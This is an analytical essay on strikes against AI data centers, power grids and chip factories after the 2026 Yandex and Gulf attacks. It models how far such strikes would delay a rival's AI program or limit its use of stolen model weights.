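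It is hard to know whom to believe. The specialists were reasoning from what fires generally do to electronics, and there is no indication that any of them had inspected the machines. They also accepted that much depended on how well the filters had kept soot out. Yandex could inspect the machines but had good reasons to play down any damage, because its customers were worried, it was about to withdraw its revenue forecast, and its government was at war. It did admit two weeks later that data had been lost, which counts slightly in its favor. But customers would have noticed the missing files anyway, while very few outsiders can check the state of a supercomputer.

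The move fits both accounts. A company would want to get working machines away from sites an enemy had just bombed, and it would also have to take dirty ones somewhere to clean and test them.

Evidence from November hasn't settled whether the supercomputers were damaged. The headline of Udinmwen's November 14 article described them as damaged, but a headline isn't enough to outweigh a direct denial by the owner. The "critical damage" that Yandex admitted on November 10 was to equipment holding cloud customers' data, and that equipment may have been in different rooms or buildings from the supercomputers. The best evidence that the three machines are intact would be a report of them running at full speed in their new locations, but none seems to have been published yet.

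How much Ukraine achieved depends largely on whether the chips survived. If the specialists were right, the attacks may have deprived Russia of years of training capacity. By Yandex's account, they left the chips intact and interrupted the use of the machines for some weeks or months. The most pessimistic forecasts for Russia came before Yandex's statement, and they are much less convincing if the chips survived. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations also expected a setback, because Russia would struggle to replace the A100s.

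### Why data centers are exposed

In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Connor Martin writes that data centers are easy to attack because they are large, fixed in place and made up of systems that depend on each other.

The average data center has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, a little less than two American football fields. AI sites can be far larger. Stargate UAE, a campus that Iran has threatened to attack, was originally planned to cover ten square miles, though the Emirati government is reportedly revising the plan. Most data centers are above ground and visible to satellites. Their fences, cameras and guards protect them from intruders but not from missiles.

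Owners also can't move a data center when they expect an attack. Martin contrasts this with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October. Companies can't easily build a replacement wherever they like either, because construction is slow and expensive and not every location is suitable.

The damage in the Gulf shows how much the systems inside a data center depend on each other. Servers that survive an explosion are useless without electricity, and water from fire hoses can ruin machines that the fire never reached. An attacker can therefore shut down a data center for a long time without destroying most of its chips. That may be enough to disrupt banking, but an attacker who wants to hold back an AI program has to worry about the surviving chips, because the owner may be able to reuse them elsewhere.

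If Yandex's account is true, it did this. The company says it moved its supercomputers out of the bombed sites within 18 days of the first attack. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, quoted the company as saying it would spread them over different sites, which is possible because the three machines work independently.

Yandex's three machines were small enough to move, however. When the company announced them in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100 chips in fewer than 500 servers. That is about 1,200 H100-equivalents, since an A100 has roughly a third of an H100's computing power. Colossus 2 has more than 900 times as many. Trucks could carry the servers away, and many ordinary data centers could supply the few megawatts they need. To run most of the chips from a site like Colossus 2 elsewhere, the owner would have to find hundreds of megawatts of spare power. A frontier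 developer might therefore lose the use of its chips for much longer than Yandex did, even if few were broken.

### How little this reveals about attacking an AI leader

Iran and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked data centers, and the attacks widened those wars somewhat. But an American president who bombed a Chinese data center in peacetime would start a war, or at least give China a reason to start one.

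The attacks on Yandex show that bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons need not lead to nuclear war, but they don't establish that an attacker can get away with it. Russia was already firing missiles and drones at Ukraine's cities and power stations, and it had plenty of ways to retaliate without using nuclear weapons. Losing some cloud computing also posed no threat to the Russian state. A preventive strike, by contrast, would target the program that a rival government considered most important to its future, and that government might fear that more attacks would follow.

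The Gulf attacks are even weaker evidence about nuclear escalation. Amazon is American, but the sites were in Bahrain and the UAE, neither of which has nuclear weapons. The United States was already bombing Iran and did not need a new reason to continue.

None of the attacks hit a leading AI program. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and expects the attacks to have almost no effect on the global AI race. Russia lacks advanced chips, and many of its engineers left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centers. An attacker would have to hit many more sites to do comparable harm to an American program that has a dozen large sites and rents capacity elsewhere.

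Local conditions also helped the attackers. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia did not have enough air defenses for such a large country. It was also unclear why the defenses near Yandex's sites had failed. Iran could attack the same targets again over several months, whereas a government relying on one limited strike would have to do enough damage the first time.

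Iran and Ukraine also had aims that strikes could achieve quickly. Iran wanted to punish the United States and the Gulf states that hosted US forces, and Ukraine wanted ordinary Russians to feel the war. Disrupting payments and taxi services served those aims on the first day. A preventive strike would succeed only if it greatly delayed the rival's next AI model, and the attacker might not know for a year whether it had.

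The attacks of 2026 are a better guide to a war already under way. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, both would have recent examples of armies treating an enemy's data centers much like refineries or power stations. Each might attack the other's data centers to disrupt its economy and armed forces, even if neither government had ever worried about superintelligence.

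## Data centers, power and chip factories: how long their loss would delay a program

A country can rebuild its data centers after an attack as long as it has electricity and a supply of new chips. A rival could therefore attack the data centers, their power supply, or the factories that make AI chips. The choice affects how soon the AI program would slow down, how long recovery would take and who else would suffer.

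### What a program would lose

A single data center holds only a small part of the world's compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If the total has since grown 2.5-fold a year, it is now about 35 million, and Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 3 percent of it. Chipmakers can replace that much quickly. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is almost enough for two sites the size of Colossus 2.

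Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. At that share, China would have roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents on its own soil, and the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia would hold less than 4 percent of them. An attacker would need a long list of sites in either country, and the list would soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the world's largest site at some point since August 2024.

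An attack on the power supply would stop the chips from running but leave them intact. It might idle several data centers that share a source of power, but they could resume work once power returned, or sooner if their owners connected to another source or brought in generators. Some AI campuses already produce their own electricity. Repair crews can fix some kinds of damage quickly, but manufacturers build the heaviest equipment to order, so the delay would depend on what was hit and whether anyone had a spare.

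Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid repeatedly since October 2022, causing long blackouts, but engineers have kept restoring service and the authorities have rationed the remaining power. A government that considered AI vital to its survival could also ration power, and supply data centers before homes and shops. The United States has more than 1,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, and Colossus 2 needs about one. Getting that much power to a particular site can be difficult, but the country would not run out. To keep an AI program short of electricity for a year, an attacker might have to black out much of the country, which would harm the public long before it harmed the program.

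Destroying a chip factory leaves existing compute intact but cuts off future supply. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of the compute that will exist in two years has yet to be installed.

| | Data centers | Power supply | Advanced chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that depends on it | The chips installed there | Every chip it feeds | Nearly all future chips |
| When the program feels the loss | At once | At once | After some months, then increasingly |
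| What recovery requires | New chips, a building and power | Repairs or another source | A new factory, its machines and trained staff |
| Who else suffers | Customers of the same site | Everyone on the same grid | Buyers of electronics worldwide |

### The arithmetic of replacement

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). The rate was about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

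If the installed stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as sales, a country with a stock of 1 today would have 2.5^*t* after *t* years without an attack. That rate is close to the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over one year that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

If an attack destroys 90 percent of the stock but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country recovers in about 8 months. It has 0.1 of its original stock left and receives 2.5^*t* − 1 in new chips over *t* years, for a total of 2.5^*t* − 0.9. The stock returns to its original level of 1 when 2.5^*t* equals 1.9.

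Without the attack, the country would have had 1.9 by then, so it has not fully recovered. A better measure is the lag, or how much later the country reaches a given level than it would have without the attack. After one year it has 1.6 instead of 2.5. Without the attack it would have reached 1.6 at about six months, so it is about six months behind. After two years it has 5.35 instead of 6.25 and is only two months behind.

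If deliveries also fall by 90 percent, the stock is 0.1 + 0.1 × (2.5^*t* − 1), which simplifies to 0.1 × 2.5^*t*. The stock therefore stays at a tenth of what it would have been. Tenfold growth takes about 2.5 years at this rate, so the country remains about 2.5 years behind for as long as deliveries stay low.

An attacker could also cut deliveries by 90 percent and leave the existing chips alone. The lag would then start at zero and grow.

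| What the attack removes | Lag after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 11 months | 6 months | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| 90% of new deliveries | 5 months | 10 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Both | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |

The better target therefore depends on how close the rival is to the capability the attacker fears. If the rival is six months away, destroying data centers causes about twice as much lag as cutting off new chips, but cutting off chips causes more if the rival is a year or more away. An attack on factories would take effect more slowly than the table suggests, because chips that had already left the factory would continue to arrive.

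The results are sensitive to the growth rate. Emberson estimated earlier, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate the country would regain its old stock in about six and a half months, and losing both chips and deliveries would put it 23 months behind. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, those figures would rise to 19 months and more than five and a half years. A strike would therefore do more lasting harm after the boom had ended than during it.

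The calculation also underestimates the delay in some ways. It counts only the chips a country has now, which leaves out the work lost before replacements arrive. Measured by all the computing the country has ever done, losing 90 percent of its stock leaves it five months behind after one year and still four months behind after two. New chips also need buildings and power, and an attack might destroy sites under construction along with finished ones. The country couldn't easily buy extra chips to catch up, because demand already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and it would have to take them from other customers.

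### Taiwan's factories

An attacker who wanted a lasting effect would have to reduce deliveries of new chips, which for the United States would mean losing chips from Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, and much of the later production work is done on the island too. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's competing system depends on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI hired TSMC to make its first in-house chip. A new chip factory elsewhere would replace only part of this network.

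New chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took less than three years from the start of construction. For both, TSMC could draw on experienced engineers in Taiwan and undamaged suppliers. A country trying to replace TSMC during a war over Taiwan might have neither.

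Repairing a damaged factory can be much quicker. In March 2021, a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Naka, Japan, that made chips for cars, and the company restored full output in about three months. But the fire affected only a small part of one building, and many customers and suppliers sent people to help.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and President Trump expects the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will make a real difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because of labor and water shortages. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain is irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

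Chip factories on American soil would still need imports. American chipmakers buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68 percent is made there, according to an industry report described in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that more than 5 percent comes from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. *No Gas, No Chips* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) concludes that the American chip industry can't realistically become self-sufficient, but that second suppliers and mineral reserves would greatly reduce China's leverage.

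Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would harm far more than AI. TSMC also makes chips for phones, computers, cars and medical equipment, and its customers could not simply order them from another supplier. A much milder shortage in 2021 forced carmakers on several continents to stop production lines.

Losing Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research by Daniel Carey, who traced how much of the money spent on finished goods and services ends up with chipmakers. The share is $15.20 of every $1,000 spent in China and $5.70 in the United States, which makes China 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in supply. Carey's figures cover chips from every country, including China, so they are only a rough guide to what losing Taiwan's chips would cost.

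Chinese AI developers would also lose access to new Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes. Some of those chips reach China illegally. Stewart reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

China's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories gives it a reason to spare them, but that reason may weaken. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad. If Chinese factories could eventually supply those companies, China's AI program would lose less in a war that destroyed TSMC.

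The United States has less need to bomb factories to reduce China's chip supply, because export controls already reduce it without killing anyone. Huawei produces only a small fraction as much computing power as Nvidia, so a strike on Chinese data centers combined with strict controls could cause a much longer delay than the same strike on a country with access to TSMC. How much longer would depend on smuggling, China's use of data centers abroad, and how fast its own chip output grows.

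### A simulation of larger attacks

In 2026 a researcher published a simulation of attacks on AI hardware that accounts for improvements in software. If a new training method needs half as many calculations to reach the same result, each chip can do as much training as two did before. "Effective compute" is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it, so it includes growth in both.

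The simulation uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, of how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and later a superintelligence. The growth of the world's hardware comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, which the researcher divided between countries and sites using Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack because the researcher assumes that the United States partly closes off China's imports, smuggling and rented access. Another model from the AI Futures Project is used to estimate how much faster software improves when researchers have more compute.

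Each simulated attack removes some of the country's hardware, and the simulation calculates how much later the country reaches each milestone. The researcher varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attack also hit the supply chain, whether it was a single attack or a continuing campaign, and whether the government pooled the surviving chips.

A minimal attack hits either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's present compute hardly changes when the country reaches superintelligence, because so many new chips are on the way. Destroying the factories that make and package advanced chips causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. There are only about ten such factories, and their loss would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if their suppliers were unharmed. But this works well only if the attack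 comes early, because by the time powerful AI systems exist, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

A **medium attack** hits data centers and chip factories together. The peak delay is not much longer than from attacking the factories alone, but the attack stays effective until a later date because a country that has lost its installed chips needs the factories to replace them.

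**Maximal attacks.** The attacker destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month. If the chip factories have also lost 90 percent of their output, only about 1 percent of the planned new compute is built and survives. By the replacement arithmetic, a country held to 1 percent of its planned stock would be five years behind.

In the simulation, however, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays the program by more than three years, because improving software lets the country do more with its remaining chips. The researcher suggests a rough range of one to five years for extensive attacks in general. Hardware strikes alone never stop a country that is determined to continue.

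Even a delay of several years would require strikes on several dozen targets, a count the researcher considers conservative. One target can include several buildings that an attacker would have to destroy separately. It is also unclear whether any military could reach them all inside a great power. By comparison, the United States struck only three nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025.

Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War illustrates the difference between a single attack and a campaign. In 1943 American bombers badly damaged the factories at Schweinfurt that made many of Germany's ball bearings. Germany drew on its stocks, bought more bearings from Sweden and spread production over other sites, and its total arms output kept rising until the middle of 1944. Allied attacks on German fuel plants, which began in earnest in May 1944, did far more damage because the bombers returned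 whenever the Germans had made repairs. By September Germany was producing almost no aviation fuel. However, the Allies were already fighting a total war, against a country without nuclear weapons.

### Pooling the surviving chips

Normally, a country's AI companies compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take most of the surviving chips and give them to its best developer. In the simulation, that developer receives nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute and nine-tenths of any added later, and uses it only for research. This almost cancels the effect of a medium attack.

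Suppose, for example, that the leading developer has 20 percent of the country's compute, an invented figure. If it uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, as the leading company does at the start of the simulation, 12.6 percent of the national total is left for research. An attack then destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what remains, all for research. That is 9 percent of the original national total, so the country's most important research program has lost less than a third of its compute.

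If the attack had destroyed only 80 percent, the developer would have had 18 percent for research, up from 12.6 percent before the attack. After an attack on factories alone, it could have 90 percent for research, about seven times its original research capacity. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might therefore speed it up by frightening Washington into a takeover.

A few companies own most AI chips, which might make pooling them easier to organize. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. But banks, hospitals and other businesses that rent those chips would lose service while the country was dealing with an attack.

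The simulation may also make pooling look too effective. It assumes the government acts in the same month as the attack, which would be very fast for such a large seizure of private property. If the attacker had destroyed the biggest sites, the surviving chips would be scattered across smaller ones. They could run many separate experiments or copies of a finished model, but a single large training run would be harder because it needs fast connections between its chips.

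A more basic objection is that the government might have pooled the country's compute even without an attack, in which case pooling would not offset the losses. The researcher expects the fears that would lead a rival to attack, such as losing the race to superintelligence, to push governments toward nationalizing AI as well. If the country was already about to give its leading developer 90 percent of its compute, an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the total would leave that developer with a tenth of what it would otherwise have had.

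### Would the defender keep racing?

The simulation assumes that the country spends whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. Private companies would probably not do this on their own. The researcher acknowledges that investors and insurers would hesitate to back a new data center that might be bombed as soon as it opened. The government would therefore have to cover much of the cost.

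The Soviet Union in 1941 is a better guide than the slow repairs in the Gulf and Iran to how fast a government would rebuild in an emergency, because Soviet leaders believed their country's survival was at stake. In the second half of that year, they moved more than 1,500 large industrial enterprises east, out of reach of the German army, and many were producing weapons again within months. If Chinese or American leaders believed their country's survival depended on AI, they might make almost any sacrifice to rebuild. They could also decide that racing had brought them close to a nuclear war and agree to limits. The delay would then last longer than the simulation predicts, but much of it would result from the agreement.

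### Would software keep improving?

The other important assumption is that researchers continue to find better methods after losing most of their hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, software improvements alone could produce the equivalent of more than three years of progress at recent rates. The paper acknowledges that its model is speculative and relies heavily on guesswork. But if it is roughly right, a strike at that stage might achieve very little unless it destroyed nearly all the chips running those AI systems.

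However, better methods may depend on more hardware, because researchers have to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. In another report, Forethought considers the objection that finding better algorithms might require fast-growing compute, and that the time needed to train each new system might hold back progress. In that case, destroying chips would slow down software too, and the total delay would be longer than the loss of hardware alone would cause.

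The simulation uses an intermediate assumption, that software improves more slowly with less compute but doesn't stop. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, losing some of it slows progress only a little at first, but the slowdown grows steeply as the remaining compute approaches zero. Much of the uncertainty about the length of the delay therefore comes from not knowing how much research a few surviving data centers could do. Nobody has measured this, because no leading developer has ever had to work with only a tenth of its chips.

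### The cost of waiting for evidence

An attacker who expects a rival to reach superintelligence in two years would do best to cut off its chip supply now. By the replacement arithmetic, losing 90 percent of deliveries would leave the rival 18 months behind at the end of those two years. If the attacker waits until superintelligence is six months away, the same attack would set the rival back only five months, and the attacker would also have to destroy the data centers, which would probably be larger and more numerous by then.

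But two years in advance, no government could be sure that superintelligence was coming. Leaders would have to start a war between nuclear powers, and possibly wreck the world's chip supply, because of a forecast. In the worked example of preventive war, a state did better to wait if it thought a breakthrough unlikely enough. A year and a half later, the evidence might persuade leaders to strike, but by then the rival would already have most of the chips it needed.

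## Whether destroying compute can undo a theft of model weights

A country that has stolen a finished model doesn't need to train it, so bombing its data centers could only limit what it does with the model. Running one copy takes a handful of chips, but running many copies at once or trying to improve the model takes hundreds of thousands if done on a scale that would worry a great power.

### Keeping the thief from running the model

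Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another city in about 13 minutes.

To run the model at a useful speed, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold all the weights. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes. That is enough even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Performance*. The server needs roughly as much electricity as a dozen American homes, and many ordinary buildings could supply it.

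China could also use its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight would barely hold the stolen weights and 16 would hold them comfortably. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of them, the rest would still make more than 5,000 groups of 16. To leave China too few chips to run the model, the attacker would have to destroy more than 99.99 percent of the Huawei chips and nearly all the Nvidia chips in the country.

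Destroying every copy of the file would be just as hard. If the thief kept copies in ten places, and the attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 35 percent. With 50 copies, it would be about half a percent. The attacker would also never know how many copies the thief had made.

The thief could also give the model to an ally or publish it. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks a government is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically. A government that had already been bombed over the theft would have less reason to keep the theft secret, so a strike could make publication more likely.

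### Limiting the number of copies

Replacing much of a country's office work would take millions of copies of a model, but some dangerous uses need very few. Stewart reports that in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state that wanted a stolen model for hacking could lose most of its chips and still do a great deal of harm.

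The following example shows how much a strike could reduce the scale. It counts agents, meaning copies of the model that each work through a long task without supervision. The assumptions are:

- The state has 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly China's domestic total.
- It uses half of them to run the stolen model.
- Each H100-equivalent runs one agent, an invented round figure.
- Agents work around the clock, so each puts in as many hours per week as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

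| | Chips left (H100-equivalents) | Agents at once | Equivalent full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 3,500,000 | 1,750,000 | 7.4 million |
| After losing 90 percent | 350,000 | 175,000 | 735,000 |
| The same, with nine-tenths of the survivors running the model | 350,000 | 315,000 | 1.3 million |

The last row assumes that the government takes the surviving chips from less urgent work and pools them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists likely users of AI compute outside the leading labs, including smaller developers and the systems that recommend videos and products.

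The number of agents per chip is very uncertain. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The number depends partly on memory, because long tasks require storing the agent's record of its work as well as the weights. SemiAnalysis describes how operators move some of that record to slower storage. A government willing to accept slower agents could also run more of them. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, measures how many agents a system can support per megawatt while each stays above a minimum speed. This uncertainty doesn't affect the proportion lost, because running three agents per chip instead of one would triple every number in the last two columns.

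The example also leaves out the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews. Strikes on China would not damage these chips, but their owners could cut off access. Putting a stolen model on a foreign company's servers would also be risky for the thief.

A state short of chips could save the stolen model for the hardest tasks and use one that needs less compute for everything else. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly 11 to 57 times as many as with the top models. In the example, the 175,000 chips left for running models after the strike could therefore support at least 2 million DeepSeek agents. The state would have lost much of its best AI labor, but it could run more agents than before the strike.

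Even without a strike, the United States could run far more copies of a stolen model than China could. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage in compute at about nine to one. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about nine copies for every Chinese one, and Parrack suggests using several of them to defend against each attacker. Destroying 90 percent of China's chips would raise the ratio to about 90 to one.

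The higher ratio would probably remove few dangers. If nine defenders can't stop one attacker from designing a biological weapon, for example, 90 may also fail, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If nine are enough, a strike is unnecessary. A strike makes the most difference in contests that depend on the total amount of work done, such as economic output, arms production or AI research.

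Even in those contests, running more copies of the model might not help much. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically improve what AI can do. If Naam is right, the thief gains less from running the stolen model at scale, so a strike on its data centers would remove less of its advantage.

### The falling cost of the same ability

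Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

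If the number of agents that a chip can run rises as fast as the cost falls, or 13-fold a year, a state left with a tenth of its chips could run as many agents as before in about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years), even without replacing any chips. New chips would shorten that time, especially because they tend to be better suited to running agents. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw computing power.

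Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The state would need about 6 months at the first rate and 18 months at the second. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

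A thief would probably recover more slowly than the 13-fold figure implies. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't make the chips a thief already owns any more productive. Roodman and Bye's comparison implies that computing power gets cheaper by about a third a year. Without those hardware savings, the cost would fall about 8.5-fold a year and the recovery would take 13 months. Roodman and Bye also suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. When that premium ends, customers pay less, but each chip does no more work than before.

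The stolen weights would not become 13 times cheaper to run, because most of the savings come from newer models that do the same work with less computing. The thief would eventually have to replace the stolen model. It could download a new open-weight model or use distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the stolen "teacher". Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that distillation costs less than training a model from scratch. Chinese developers have been accused of distilling American models through ordinary customer accounts, which the American companies can close. A thief with the weights would not need an account and could query the teacher as often as its chips allowed.

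A strike would most reduce the number of copies the thief could run if it came in the first months after the theft. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older abilities have become cheaper. A newly stolen frontier model would therefore probably need an unusually large number of chips.

### Improving the model without its makers

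A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer because they embody its investments in data, algorithms and compute. The main worry then was that a thief would get the results of that spending for almost nothing. That risk remains, but a developer now replaces its best model within months, so the thief also needs newer models to keep up.

Banerjee points out that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, but little about how the developer trained it. Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb than passing on its design, as Klaus Fuchs did, except that the thief can copy the weights.

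Banerjee notes two exceptions. If the developer trained the model on its internal research documents, the thief might get some of the developer's secrets by asking the model. Spies capable of stealing the weights have probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets too.

How much the missing knowledge matters depends on who stole the weights. China's AI researchers are experienced and their own models are only months behind, so they could probably work out much of what the weights don't show. A country without a serious AI industry could run the model and adjust its behavior, but would have little chance of building a successor. Bombing that country's data centers would achieve less, because it would not have improved the model much anyway.

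Chips would be the main constraint on a thief with good researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If that held for much larger losses, a lab left with a tenth of its chips would need a year to make the progress it used to make in a little less than four months. Parrack's figures are rough, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far.

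Better training methods would make up for some of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months the surviving tenth could train a model as good as the best the full stock could have trained on the day of the strike. Other developers would have better models by then, and the thief would have to learn the better methods from published research, its own staff or more spying.

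### How soon the theft stops mattering

Stealing a model can't advance China beyond that model's capabilities. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. A Chinese lab that stole the best public American model would therefore gain about that much time, after which it would probably have built an equally good model itself.

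Other countries would not have to wait much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the group's index of hacking skills in October, and was about as good as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. Specialized abilities might take longer to spread.

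A strike would have little time to work. Suppose American investigators discover a theft after three months, and the president spends another month gathering evidence and consulting allies. If the stolen model put China seven months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, four of those months will have passed before the strike. The strike can then deny China at most three months' use of the model at scale, unless it also sets back China's own research.

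A dated model can still be dangerous. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it will still be able to in five years, whatever newer models can do. Hacking skills lose value faster, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses the old one exploits. If a state considering a strike fears what the stolen model can do even when newer ones are better, the model's age is no reassurance. But destroying compute may not remove that danger either, because a few surviving copies may be enough to cause harm.

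Theft of an unreleased model could matter much more. Banerjee imagines OpenAI privately using a future model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the United States. A head start of a few months could then grow instead of disappearing, so slowing the thief by two-thirds would be valuable.

Such a strike would be meant to gain time for the United States, whose lab would still have the original model and most of its chips. The extra time would be of little use if American security remained weak. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take it overnight, and a country that had stolen one model might steal the next. Banerjee expects labs to tighten their security after a major theft, which might make another theft harder, but they could do that without a strike on China.

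### Training across several sites

A strike on a few large campuses would not destroy the many chips the thief has at smaller sites. Whether the thief could keep training advanced models would depend partly on how well those sites can work together.

In ordinary training, slow links between sites would leave the chips idle after every step. In a hypothetical example, a step takes 10 seconds, and each site has to send 2 terabytes of updates for a trillion-parameter model over a 1-terabit-per-second link. Sending the updates takes 16 seconds, so chips that had to wait would be idle more than 60 percent of the time. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, the chips would be idle less than 2 percent of the time.

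Training a model across several sites is difficult because the sites' versions drift apart between exchanges of updates. In a 2023 experiment called DiLoCo, researchers at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately and combined their changes only occasionally. The resulting model was as good as one trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication. But it was tiny by today's standards, and the method may not work as well for a frontier model. Companies can also link nearby campuses with very fast cables and train in the usual way. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers.

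A thief has an advantage because the stolen model has already been through the first stage of training, the one that most needs chips in constant contact. Later training consists largely of the model attempting tasks. Each attempt is a separate piece of inference, so small sites could run the attempts and send only the results to a central site, which would periodically send back updated weights. If the attacker destroyed the central site, the thief could use another.

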